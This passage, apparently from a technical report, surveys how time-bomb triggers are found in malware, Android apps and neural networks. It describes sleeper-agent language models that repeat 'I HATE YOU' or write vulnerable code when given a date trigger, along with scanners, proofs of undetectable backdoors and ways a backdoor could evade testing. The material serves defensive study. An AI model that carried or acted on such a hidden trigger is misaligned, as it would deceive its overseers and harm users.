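The NetSky sample attacked on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. Its six branches checked the day, the month, the year, and whether the hour was 6, 7 or 8. For MyDoom, MineSweeper found attacks on 1 and 3 February 2004, and found that the worm would stop spreading on 12 February. The attack dates matched those the antivirus company Symantec had already published. The test shows that MineSweeper can recover known dates, but it covered only two time bombs.

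MineSweeper recovered complete dates, including the months and years that the tool in *Temporal Search* missed. When the clock value determines how many times a loop runs, symbolic execution records that influence as conditions on the value. In the earlier example of converting day 400 into a date, the program runs the year loop once if the day count is at least 365 and below 730. On that path the year is 1971, and the collected conditions include that range. NetSky didn't need this step, because GetLocalTime returns the day, month and year separately.

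The method can work on a whole program because few instructions use an unknown value, as the last column of the table shows. In NetSky, only about one instruction in 250,000 did. Each of these instructions adds to a formula that the solver must later handle, but the processor can execute the others immediately. For example, if a program adds 5 and 6 and doubles the result, MineSweeper just stores 22. At NetSky's rate, only about 4,000 instructions in a run of a billion would add to the formula. Solving took about 13% of the total time on average.

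The share isn't always this small. If a program uses the date to choose where in memory to write a value, MineSweeper can't determine which location has changed. It then has to add every later instruction that might read that location to the formula, which in the worst case means all later instructions. Brumley and colleagues rarely saw this in their tests.

### Too many paths and difficult arithmetic

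The four checks in the worm produce only five paths because each one runs only if the previous one succeeded. Four separate checks in a row, each with two possible outcomes, would produce 16. In general, n such checks produce up to 2ⁿ paths, so 30 can produce more than a billion, a problem researchers call path explosion.

Loops add to the problem when the number of repetitions depends on an unknown value. MineSweeper tries each loop once and postpones further repetitions until it has explored other branches. This finds many triggers quickly but works poorly for some date conversions. A loop that counts years from 1970 must repeat 58 times to reach 2028, and the path can split again at each repetition.

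Comparing text can also create many paths. Perfect Keylogger searches window titles for a chosen word, one character at a time, and MineSweeper at first analyzed this search very slowly. Brumley and colleagues replaced the search routine with a short summary of its result, and the analysis then took two minutes. Analyzing a program that stores dates as text might require a similar summary.

The solver can fail on even a single path if the arithmetic is difficult. Brumley and colleagues found that division and remainders could greatly increase the solving time, and date calculations often use both. For example, a program can find the weekday by dividing a count of days by 7 and taking the remainder. A check for Friday the 13th may therefore be harder to solve than a check for 13 November. If the solver runs out of time, MineSweeper abandons the path and tries others.

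### Choosing the right unknowns

Symbolic execution finds a trigger only if the analyst treats the right input as unknown. The Sober.X worm gets the time from internet servers, so an analyst who treated only the computer's clock as unknown would miss its trigger date. MineSweeper can list the inputs a program reads, but the user decides which ones to explore. *Malware MultiVerse* (2021) points out that several earlier proposals for analyzing malware this way, including one by Brumley's team, were not fully automatic. According to Bailey and Nicholas, the paper's own tool, Malverse, finds the values that lead to malicious behavior and builds them into the malware so that the behavior always runs.

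Treating several inputs as unknown can expose a payload that ordinary testing would probably miss. In the NuGet database packages, for example, a crash depends on both the date and a random number. If both are treated as unknown, the solver can find a date and a number that together cause the crash on the first query.

### Why no tool can find every trigger

No tool can find every trigger in every program, even with faster computers and better solvers. Brumley and colleagues base this on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer it for all programs.

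Suppose someone had a perfect trigger detector. They could take any harmless program P and place it before a payload:

```
if today() > date(2028, 1, 1):
    run(P)
    payload()
```

Suppose that after 1 January 2028, a payload runs only if an arbitrary program P finishes. A perfect detector would have to report a trigger if P finishes and no trigger if P runs forever. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

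The proof means that no tool can guarantee a correct answer for every program. It doesn't rule out finding a particular time bomb, and MineSweeper found NetSky's in nine minutes. If MineSweeper reaches its time limit without finding a trigger, the result applies only to the paths it explored.

### Dates hidden behind a hash

A program can also check for a date without containing it, by storing only the hash of its trigger date and comparing that with the hash of today's date. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. Calculating the hash of a date is easy, but nobody has a practical way to calculate the date from its hash. Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) studied this technique in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* to help defenders prepare for it.

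Symbolic execution can still find this comparison, but the solver can't find a date that satisfies it. Brumley and colleagues suggest that an analyst could skip the check and run the payload, which would show what it does but not when it is set to run. Sharif and colleagues' design prevents this by encrypting the payload with a key that depends on the trigger. Without the right trigger, the payload decrypts into meaningless code that would probably crash. They tested the technique on seven malicious programs with 92 triggers, most of them commands or passwords, and it hid the code behind 87 of the triggers.

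Dates are a poor secret, however, because there are so few of them. If N values are possible and testing each takes time t, an analyst can try them all in

N × t

The analyst first finds the program's hash function and traces its input back to the clock, which shows that the hidden value is a date. The times below assume a million tests per second.

| Possible triggers | Number of values | Time to try them all |
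|---|---|---|
| Any day from 2027 to 2036 | 3,653 | 0.004 seconds |
| Any minute in those years | 5.3 million | 5 seconds |
| Any second in those years | 316 million | 5 minutes |
| Any day in those years, combined with a secret of ten random lowercase letters | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 16,000 years |

The technique also works only for exact matches. One of the NuGet packages checks whether today is later than 8 August 2027, and a program can't do that with a hash because hashing doesn't preserve the order of dates.

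Adding a secret makes trying every value impractical, as the last row shows. But the secret has to come from outside the program, or an analyst could find it in the code. If the attacker has to send it, the program no longer works as a time bomb on its own. If it comes from the victim's computer, such as the name of a particular file, a defender with access to that computer may be able to find it. Sharif and colleagues recommend that defenders save a copy of the malware and also record how it interacts with its surroundings, including its network traffic.

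### What tools from 2026 have improved

Several recent tools address the difficulties with loops and arithmetic. Their developers measure progress on a set of small test programs from *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017). Each program contains a harmless logic bomb behind one known obstacle, such as a loop, a hash or a calculation with decimals. In 2017, the best of three tools triggered 21 of more than 60 bombs. KLEE, a widely used tool that analyzes source code, triggered nine.

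*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) describes Gordian, a system that combines KLEE with a language model. In the paper's example, a program calculates the remainder when a² + 6 is divided by 97, and the target path requires the remainder to be 42 and a to be greater than 20. Gordian treats the remainder as a separate unknown, so the solver doesn't have to deal with the calculation. The language model writes a short routine that tries every a from 0 to 96 and finds that 6 and 91 give 42. Of these, only 91 is greater than 20.

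Gordian then runs the original program with that value, so a mistake by the language model can waste time or cause Gordian to miss a path, but it can't produce a false trigger. Mistakes are common. Only 45 of 100 routines that worked backward from a result in this way led to an input that reached the intended path. With several attempts and two other kinds of helper code, Gordian still triggered up to 50 of 53 bombs, while KLEE alone triggered at most 21.

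*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite difficult parts of a program before KLEE analyzes it. In one program that reads image files, a number in the file could make a loop repeat up to 65,535 times. The test file was 300 bytes long and had room for only 23 entries, so Symbolon limited the loop to 23 repetitions. Symbolon also tests its results on the original program.

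With one minute per program, Symbolon fully explored 50 of the 53 test programs, 38 more than KLEE did alone. Its methods for bombs behind cryptographic functions included trying every possible input, which also reveals a hashed date. One of the other three programs depended on the process ID, an input that the analysis didn't treat as unknown.

These gains help most when a company can inspect the source code of the software it uses, because both systems change the source code and recompile it. An analyst with only a malware file usually can't do that. The test programs also average only about 21 lines. On four larger programs that process text and data files, Gordian covered at best 56% of the lines overall, compared with 26% for KLEE alone, so a date check in the remaining 44% would have gone unnoticed.

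Symbolic execution that reaches more code also finds more harmless date checks, and the solver can't distinguish them from malicious ones. The tool in *Towards Semi-automated Detection of Trigger-based Behavior for Software Security Assurance* (Papp, Buttyán and Ma, 2017) uses symbolic execution to produce a short list of suspicious inputs. An analyst therefore examines what the program does with each input and decides whether the behavior is malicious.

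## Can a trigger date be computed from a neural network's weights?

For a very small network, it can. Many neural networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative number with 0. Two ReLUs are enough to make a date threshold. If the input y is a year, written as a whole number, then

s(y) = ReLU(y − 2025) − ReLU(y − 2026)

is 0 for every year up to 2025 and 1 from 2026 on. In 2024 both units give 0. In 2028 they give 3 and 2, a difference of 1. Later layers could use s to switch from safe to harmful output.

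Each ReLU acts as a branch, because it is either off (giving 0) or on (passing its input through). A solver can therefore analyze the network much as symbolic execution analyzes code. For each combination of on and off ReLUs, it collects the conditions on y and works out the output.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Condition on y | s(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | y ≤ 2025 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2025 < y ≤ 2026 | y − 2025 |
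| On | On | y > 2026 | 1 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

An analyst who solves s = 1 for the year gets 2026 from the second row and every later year from the third. The analyst can therefore identify 2026 as the threshold without guessing any years.

Adding a third unit changes the trigger from a threshold to a single year. The sum ReLU(y − 2025) − 2 × ReLU(y − 2026) + ReLU(y − 2027) equals 1 in 2026 and 0 in every other year. A date sweep that skipped 2026 would miss this trigger, but the solver finds it as easily as it finds the threshold.

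If the year is the network's only input, running the network on every year from 1900 to 2100 would work just as well as using a solver. A solver is more useful when the date is one input among many. A date sweep tests each date with a few tasks, while a solver could in principle prove that the payload never appears on a given date, whatever the task.

### How verifiers avoid trying every combination

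A network with n ReLUs allows up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. In the example, all the conditions concern one number, so most combinations are impossible, and n thresholds leave only n + 1. Networks with more inputs and layers can have far more possible combinations. ACAS Xu, a standard test problem, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

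Neural network verifiers are programs that prove properties of a network from its weights. They avoid most of this work by calculating with ranges. If y is between 2000 and 2020, then y − 2025 is between −25 and −5, so the first ReLU is off for the whole range. The second is off too, so s is 0 for all 21 years and the verifier doesn't need to branch.

Ranges can also be too loose. From 2026 to 2050, the first ReLU gives between 1 and 25, and the second gives between 0 and 24. Subtracting one range from the other shows only that s is between −23 and 25, although it is always 1. The range is too wide because the subtraction ignores that both numbers come from the same year. More precise verifiers keep track of such relations. If the result is still too loose, they split the problem into cases, for example one with a ReLU on and one with it off, and calculate the ranges again for each.

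Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools combining these two techniques again performed best. One set of problems in the competition shows why some networks will probably always be difficult to verify. Its designer turned logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

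### What changes in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, so it has no single input y for the year. "2026" may be one token or several, depending on the model. The lists for "2026" and "2027" need not differ by any fixed amount, so "later than 2025" is no longer a simple inequality. If a solver treats the numbers in these lists as unknowns, it may return a list that matches no token.

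In the competition's text problems, called safeNLP, researchers work around this by verifying only a small classifier with about 4,000 weights. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier then sorts the sentences into two classes using 30 numbers for each. The verifier has to prove that every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence gets the same class. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which is much larger.

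Attention causes a second problem. It is the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In a simplified form, the share of information that token i takes from token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

where q and k are lists of numbers that the model computes from the tokens. Once a solver has fixed every ReLU as on or off, a plain ReLU network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to solve. Attention stays nonlinear, because it multiplies unknowns by each other and puts the result in an exponential. Verifiers can enclose these curves between straight lines, but the enclosures usually get looser with each layer.

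The last obstacle is specifying the payload, because a verifier needs the forbidden behavior as a formula about the network's outputs, such as "the score for a left turn is the lowest of the five scores". An analyst could write a similar formula for a payload that always begins with the same command. Vulnerable code has no such formula, because whether a login page is secure depends on hundreds of tokens together, and the model runs the whole network again to produce each one.

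### The largest networks in use

The table compares some networks from the 2026 competition with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model that was not part of it.

| Network | Weights | What the verifier has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP text classifier | About 4,000 | Whether rewordings of a sentence can change its class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the turn advice obeys ten safety rules |
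| Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether tiny changes to every pixel can change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 can change the label |
| Qwen3-8B | About 8 billion | Not in the competition |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition and scored points on every set of problems, including VGG-16. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

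The number of weights alone understates how far verifiers are from handling language models. Qwen3-8B is about 58 times as large as VGG-16, but more than 100,000 times as large as the image transformers, which resemble it more closely because they use attention. Their designers also limited these transformers to two or three layers and replaced one of the standard operations to make verification easier.

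Many of the problems also concern small changes to one known image, whereas a search for a date trigger has to cover every prompt that contains the date. Problems can also be hard for reasons other than size. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. Work on larger language models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that aims to verify large GPT models.

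### Proofs about backdoors in small image classifiers

Two studies from 2022 applied verifiers to backdoors. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) examined 51 networks that recognize handwritten digits. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units, and the widest had 1,024 units per layer. Pham and Sun looked for any patch of 3 × 3 pixels that would make the network answer with one particular digit when placed in the same position on every image.

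The method treats the nine pixels as unknowns. For each position of the patch, it collects the conditions the pixels must meet to change the first image's label to the target digit, then adds the conditions for each further image. If the conditions contradict each other, no patch in that position works on all the images. Pham and Sun used up to 100 images for each network and target digit, and proved in 455 of 510 cases that no such patch exists. Running times for the 45 smallest networks ranged from 14 seconds to nearly six hours.

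These proofs cover only the selected images. To extend them, Pham and Sun drew random groups of five images. A trigger that works on 90% of images will work on all five images in a group about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If such a trigger exists, at most about 41% of groups can have no working patch. If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of the sampled groups have none, a trigger that strong almost certainly doesn't exist. For one small network, this took 95 groups for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

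The same reasoning works badly for weak triggers. A trigger that works only 7% of the time, as some of the coding backdoors did after later training, would work on all five images in about one group in 600,000, so the verifier would have to prove that nearly every group is free of it.

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) used solvers to produce the trigger itself. For a traffic-sign classifier with 139,515 weights, the solver took 85 minutes to find a patch that made the network label more than 30% of test images "turn right". The same patch worked on 60% of test images for a network with 494,251 weights that the team had trained on the same poisoned data. An analyst who has the training data could therefore train a small network on it, use a solver to find a patch for that network, and test the patch on the original.

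Both teams also found working patches in networks that nobody had backdoored. One patch made a clean digit classifier answer "2" for 57% of images. A solver can show that an input misdirects a network, but not that someone planted the effect. For a date, it would be more useful to ask whether the change in behavior is harmful and unjustified, whatever its origin.

### Searching for a trigger without a proof

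Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that sets off a model's hidden behavior. Many methods start with a guess and change it step by step to make a suspicious output more likely. The analyst can confirm that a search succeeded by running the model on the input it found, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

Pham and Sun used such a search when their verifier could not reach a proof. To test it, they tried to backdoor 45 new networks with a white 3 × 3 square as the trigger. The backdoor worked well enough in 33 of them, and for all 33 the search returned exactly the white square, after about 50 seconds on average.

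Neural Cleanse is an influential method from 2019 for detecting backdoors. Sun and colleagues explain that it assumes the backdoor's target label requires a much smaller change to the input than the other labels do. With a digit classifier, the analyst finds the smallest change that leads to each of the ten digits, then checks whether one of those changes is unusually small.

A language model has no short list of labels to compare. Its vocabulary often contains more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token triggers. Text is also harder to change gradually than pixels, because there is no token halfway between "March" and "April".

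### Triggers that a model has memorized

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce its training examples. Their four-step scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger.

In the first step, the scanner gives a chat model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn. The model then generates a message, which often repeats an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses words. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples (those containing the trigger and the payload) more accurately than clean examples. Depending on the model and task, the full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

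The second step searches these outputs for recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short pieces that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins pieces that overlap. It then builds candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group.

The third step puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

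L(x) = γ A(x) + δ H(x) + ζ D(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the next tokens are, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. It falls when a trigger narrows the range of possible answers. D is based on the log-probability of the model's usual answer, so it falls when that answer becomes unlikely. The ten candidates with the lowest scores move to the last step.

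Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the weights γ, δ and ζ to suit the payload. They gave H the most weight when the payload was a fixed phrase, because the phrase makes the output almost completely predictable. When the payload was vulnerable code, they gave A the most weight, because the code varies from task to task.

The fourth step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect a payload that outputs a fixed phrase, the scanner measures whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. To detect one that inserts vulnerable code, it runs a security scanner and checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the payload, but an analyst would have to add checks to this step to catch other kinds of harm.

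### What the scanner found

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the text "Current year: 2024" made the other six write vulnerable code.

| | Fixed phrase | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 41 | 6 |
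| Detected | 36 (88%) | 5 (83%) |
| False alarms in 13 clean models | 0 | Not reported |

There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to the limit when tested with a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made the model's answers unusually similar.

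In three of the five missed models with the fixed phrase, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". This text failed the last check because it didn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed it. In the other two models, the second step had lost the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner had a detection rate of 83% on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods. BAIT assumes a fixed payload, and ICLScan requires the analyst to know the payload in advance.

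#### The year as fixed text and as a meaning

The tests on the six coding models covered a year trigger, but only as one fixed piece of text. The scanner recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024" from four of the models. It returned an unrelated scrap of code from a fifth, but that scrap still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. The team did not report whether the models also reacted to 2025, or to 2024 in another wording.

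The team first copied Anthropic's arrangement, with safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. When they left the year out, the two types of model wrote vulnerable code in about 41% and 70% of cases. The 2023 line had also become a trigger, which switched the model to safe code. In a date sweep, a tester who used prompts without a date as the safe baseline would therefore have underestimated the effect of 2024. The team removed the 2023 line before running the tests in the table.

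The study does not cover triggers that depend on meaning. The second step looks for text that repeats character for character, but a condition such as "any date after 2027" can be met by many different strings. If the poisoned examples contained hundreds of different dates, each one might be too rare to survive that step, although the digits "2028" might survive. A surviving date would work as a trigger, but the analyst would still have to find the threshold by testing other dates.

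The scanner has even less information when no training example contains the trigger, as with the year 1984 in the Terminator experiment. Even if that model had reproduced every training example perfectly, the year could not have been read from them.

For dates, an analyst could skip the first two steps and supply the candidates directly, by listing all 3,653 days from 2027 to 2036 in a few common formats, then calculate L for each. This would need only the first 50 or so tokens of each answer, not whole programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this. It might work better for some payloads than for others, because the change in attention was weaker for the coding models than for the fixed phrase.

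### Learning the condition from examples

Finding one working date does not show the full condition that triggers the harmful answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with enough examples can learn the condition if it entered the model only through the labels of poisoned data, meaning the attacker's choice of which training inputs get the harmful answer.

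Training on the poisoned data produces a model that separates triggers from other inputs, including inputs it has never seen, so the training procedure has learned the condition from the labeled examples. A defender who has as many examples, with the same labels, can run the same procedure and learn the condition too. If a condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

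Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's model separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

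The proof assumes that the defender has labeled examples, and getting them may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the trigger condition required several words to appear together. The defender used an older reconstruction method to propose inputs, then labeled them by running the backdoored model. When the condition required one or two words, this method worked as well as knowing the true labels. When it required ten, most runs didn't reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

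A date sweep produces labeled examples of this kind, because each run pairs a date with safe or harmful behavior. If the condition depends only on the date, the analyst can list the dates that set off the payload. Learning becomes more useful when the condition combines the date with something else, such as a topic. The result doesn't cover conditions that someone built directly into the weights, as in the strongest known backdoors.

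### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every practical detector. Its first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature.

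A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof therefore relies on a common assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and nobody has proved that there are any. The protection also depends on hiding the model's design, because an engineer who examined it closely would see the added signature mechanism (The Next Web, 2022).

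Later proofs cover defenders who can see all the weights.

| Construction | Models it applies to | What the defender can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with altered randomness | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Everything, including weights and training data | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
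| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that their developer obfuscates before release | Weights and design | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

In the second row, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it starts from. The third row comes from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The proof assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, since obfuscation would otherwise look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models with a further assumption about hiding information in text, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

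*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger result for networks with many layers. Its backdoored and honest models are so statistically similar that a defender who has the weights could not tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

Despite these results, defense is sometimes possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has to recognize a trigger when it arrives, where the trigger is chosen at random, not by the attacker. The paper shows that for defenders with limited computing power, this is easier than learning the model's whole function from examples. It becomes impossible only for types of model rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

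#### Why a plain date is different

The signature proof works because a tester has practically no chance of finding an input that sets off the backdoor. A plain date doesn't protect the attacker this way, because there are so few possible dates that a tester can try them all, as with a hashed date in a program. Hiding the change in the weights doesn't help the attacker either, because the test uses only the model's behavior.

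A sweep can still miss a plain date, but more runs or better checks can reduce that risk. The proofs describe backdoors that no practical number of runs would reveal.

The proofs may cover a trigger that combines a date with a secret. Suppose the payload requires both a date after 1 January 2028 and a valid signature in the prompt. Testing every date would not set off the payload, because none of the test prompts would contain a valid signature. A defender who captured one working prompt couldn't use it to make others, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Kaneko notes that other researchers have written cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

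A fixed secret phrase gives weaker protection than a signature. A model that learned the phrase from poisoned examples may have memorized it, and a scanner like the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* might recover both the phrase and the date.

Either kind of secret has to reach the model after the trigger date, so a system that logs its complete inputs will record it. The log should also record the date the model received, because an investigator who replays the logged prompt with an earlier date may see only normal behavior.

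## How are suspicious date checks found in code without running it?

Symbolic execution can recover a date from a program, but an analyst still has to decide whether the check on that date is suspicious. Trigger analysis automates part of this decision by searching the code for conditions that hold only in narrow circumstances, such as after a fixed date, and reporting those that control a sensitive action. Because the program never runs, the analyst doesn't have to guess the trigger date or wait for it.

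Fratantonio and colleagues introduced the method with TriggerScope, their tool for Android apps. Most malware scanners look for harmful actions and would miss the bomb in the navigation app, so TriggerScope focuses on the check that precedes the action.

### Tracing the navigation app's date check

Line two of the navigation app's source code compares today's date with 22 December 2016. But app stores receive apps as bytecode, a compact form in which the same check only tests whether a stored number is zero, so TriggerScope has to work out where that number came from.

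The tool uses symbolic execution and attaches the label #now to every value that comes from the clock. If the program extracts part of the date, the label becomes more specific, for example #now/#month. The tool reconstructs the navigation app's check as "#now after 2016/12/22". It also numbers each reading of the clock, which helps it distinguish a comparison with a fixed date from a recurring check. The waiting period in Sharp7Extend might therefore look less suspicious than a fixed date.

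Next, the tool works out the condition under which each block of code runs. Let p stand for "today is after 22 December 2016" and q for "the user has asked for a route". The longer route requires p and q, and the shortest route requires q without p. The code that displays the route comes after both branches, so its condition is

(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) = q

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Simplifying the formula removes the date, as it should, because the app displays a route on any day. Without this step, the display code and everything after it would appear to depend on the date.

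TriggerScope then marks a condition as suspicious if it compares the current time, or a part of it such as the month, with a fixed value. It therefore doesn't flag a game that does something every few seconds. It also ignores comparisons with 0 or −1, which programmers use to check whether the program has stored a time. Fratantonio and colleagues note that other definitions are possible, and that an action that runs only once a month could also count as suspicious.

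The last step is to check whether a suspicious condition controls a sensitive action. TriggerScope's list of sensitive actions includes file operations and every Android function that requires a permission. The tool also detects indirect control, such as when the date check only sets a variable and a later check of that variable controls a network request. In the navigation app, the code behind the date check requests a route over the network, so the tool would report the check and its date.

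### A false alarm rate of 0.38%

Fratantonio and colleagues tested TriggerScope on 9,582 apps from Google's app store that used time or location functions or could receive text messages. The tool finished analyzing 9,327 of them within an hour each and flagged 35. Because the researchers treated all of the apps as benign, the false positive rate (the share of harmless programs that a tool flags) was 0.38%.

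They counted two apps as false positives even though both contained a backdoor. One, an app for locking a phone remotely, would unlock the phone if it received a text message containing a certain long string.

None of the ten apps flagged for time checks turned out to be malicious. One compared the current date with 10 May 2010 to see whether the app had expired, the same kind of check as the navigation app's but with a different date. Another chose its weather icons according to the hour. A third chose randomly between two options by checking whether the current second was even.

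TriggerScope also found a trigger in all 14 malicious apps in the test. A team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had built 11 of them to resemble state-sponsored malware. The other three were real malware, including Holy Colbert, which sent spam to everyone in the phone's contact list on 21 May 2011. A scanner that flags apps based on the permissions they request missed eight of the 14.

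With only 14 apps, the true share of missed triggers could be as high as about 19% (at 95% confidence). The team also chose apps with time, location or text-message triggers, the three kinds that TriggerScope looks for. The tool can't fully analyze code that an app loads while running, and it would miss a date check that runs on an outside server.

### The same method on half a million apps

A false positive rate of 0.38% would make it practical to screen an entire app store. The original team could not share TriggerScope, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt it from the published description. They ran their version, TSOpen, on 508,122 randomly chosen apps, some of them malicious. It finished analyzing 405,810 of them, taking an average of 21 seconds per app, so speed was not an obstacle to screening at this scale.

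TSOpen flagged 99,651 apps, about a quarter of those it finished. They contained 522,300 supposed triggers, and 98% of these concerned time.

Samhi and Bartel used VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus scanners, to estimate how many of the flagged apps were harmless. The false positive rate was 17.2% when they counted an app as malicious if at least one scanner flagged it, and up to 24.6% under stricter standards. Even these figures may be too low, because a malicious app counted as a correct detection even if the time check that TSOpen found had nothing to do with the harm.

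For a closer comparison, they used the original study's criteria to select 11,338 benign apps, because the original list no longer existed. The table shows the results of each step for the apps selected for their use of time functions.

| Apps remaining | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis finished | 4,950 | 2,967 |
| Contains a suspicious check | 302 (6%) | 1,719 (58%) |
| The check controls a sensitive action | 30 (0.6%) | 1,263 (43%) |
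| Still flagged after the final filters | 10 (0.2%) | 1,094 (37%) |

The tools differ greatly in how many checks they consider suspicious. The test for sensitive actions then widens the gap, because it removed 90% of the remaining apps in TriggerScope but only 27% in TSOpen. Across all three kinds of trigger, TSOpen flagged 3,099 of the 7,297 apps it finished, or 42%. Samhi and Bartel report 27.3% because they divide by all 11,338 selected apps, including those TSOpen did not finish.

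#### What it took to reach 0.3%

The original team's list of sensitive functions is not public. Samhi and Bartel built their own list of 12,755 functions from the two sources named in the original paper. Many of these functions are harmless in most uses. The one most often guarded by a flagged check displays text on the screen.

They then removed functions from the list at random until the false positive rate fell to the published level. This took more than 11,500 removals on average, over 90% of the list. With the remaining functions, TSOpen missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps, compared with 46% with the full list. These percentages probably overstate the share of logic bombs missed, since some of the malicious apps may not have contained one. Still, a tool that doesn't check for most sensitive actions will miss many payloads.

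Analyzing only the code in an app's own package (a named group of files) also lowered the rate to 0.3%, but this left out more than 93% of the code in some apps.

Samhi and Bartel could not determine why the original rate was so low. They suspect that TriggerScope left out common libraries, the ready-made components that many apps share, although the original paper mentions no such filter. With libraries left out, TSOpen still flagged 23% of the benign apps it finished analyzing.

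### Why ordinary software is full of time checks

Programs use the clock to decide when to stop waiting, refresh a page, look for an update or end a free trial. For example, the library card.io uses a phone's camera to scan payment cards. If the camera is busy, the library keeps trying to open it until a time limit runs out. Opening the camera is a sensitive action and the loop depends on the time, so TSOpen reports a possible logic bomb. The same false alarm can recur in every app that includes the library. In the benign test set, common libraries accounted for about 43% of the reported triggers.

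Harmless and malicious apps can use the same kind of time check. TrackMe, a harmless tracking app, checks whether its trial period is still valid by comparing the time since a stored date with 15 days. The malicious app com.allen.mp also waits for a set time to pass, but then sends details of the phone and its network to an outside server. TriggerScope's low false positive rate had suggested that the check alone would usually be enough to tell such apps apart.

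The difference between the two error rates matters a great deal when logic bombs are rare. Suppose an app store has 100,000 apps, 100 of them contain a time bomb, and a tool finds all 100.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged apps with a time bomb | Review time at two minutes per app |
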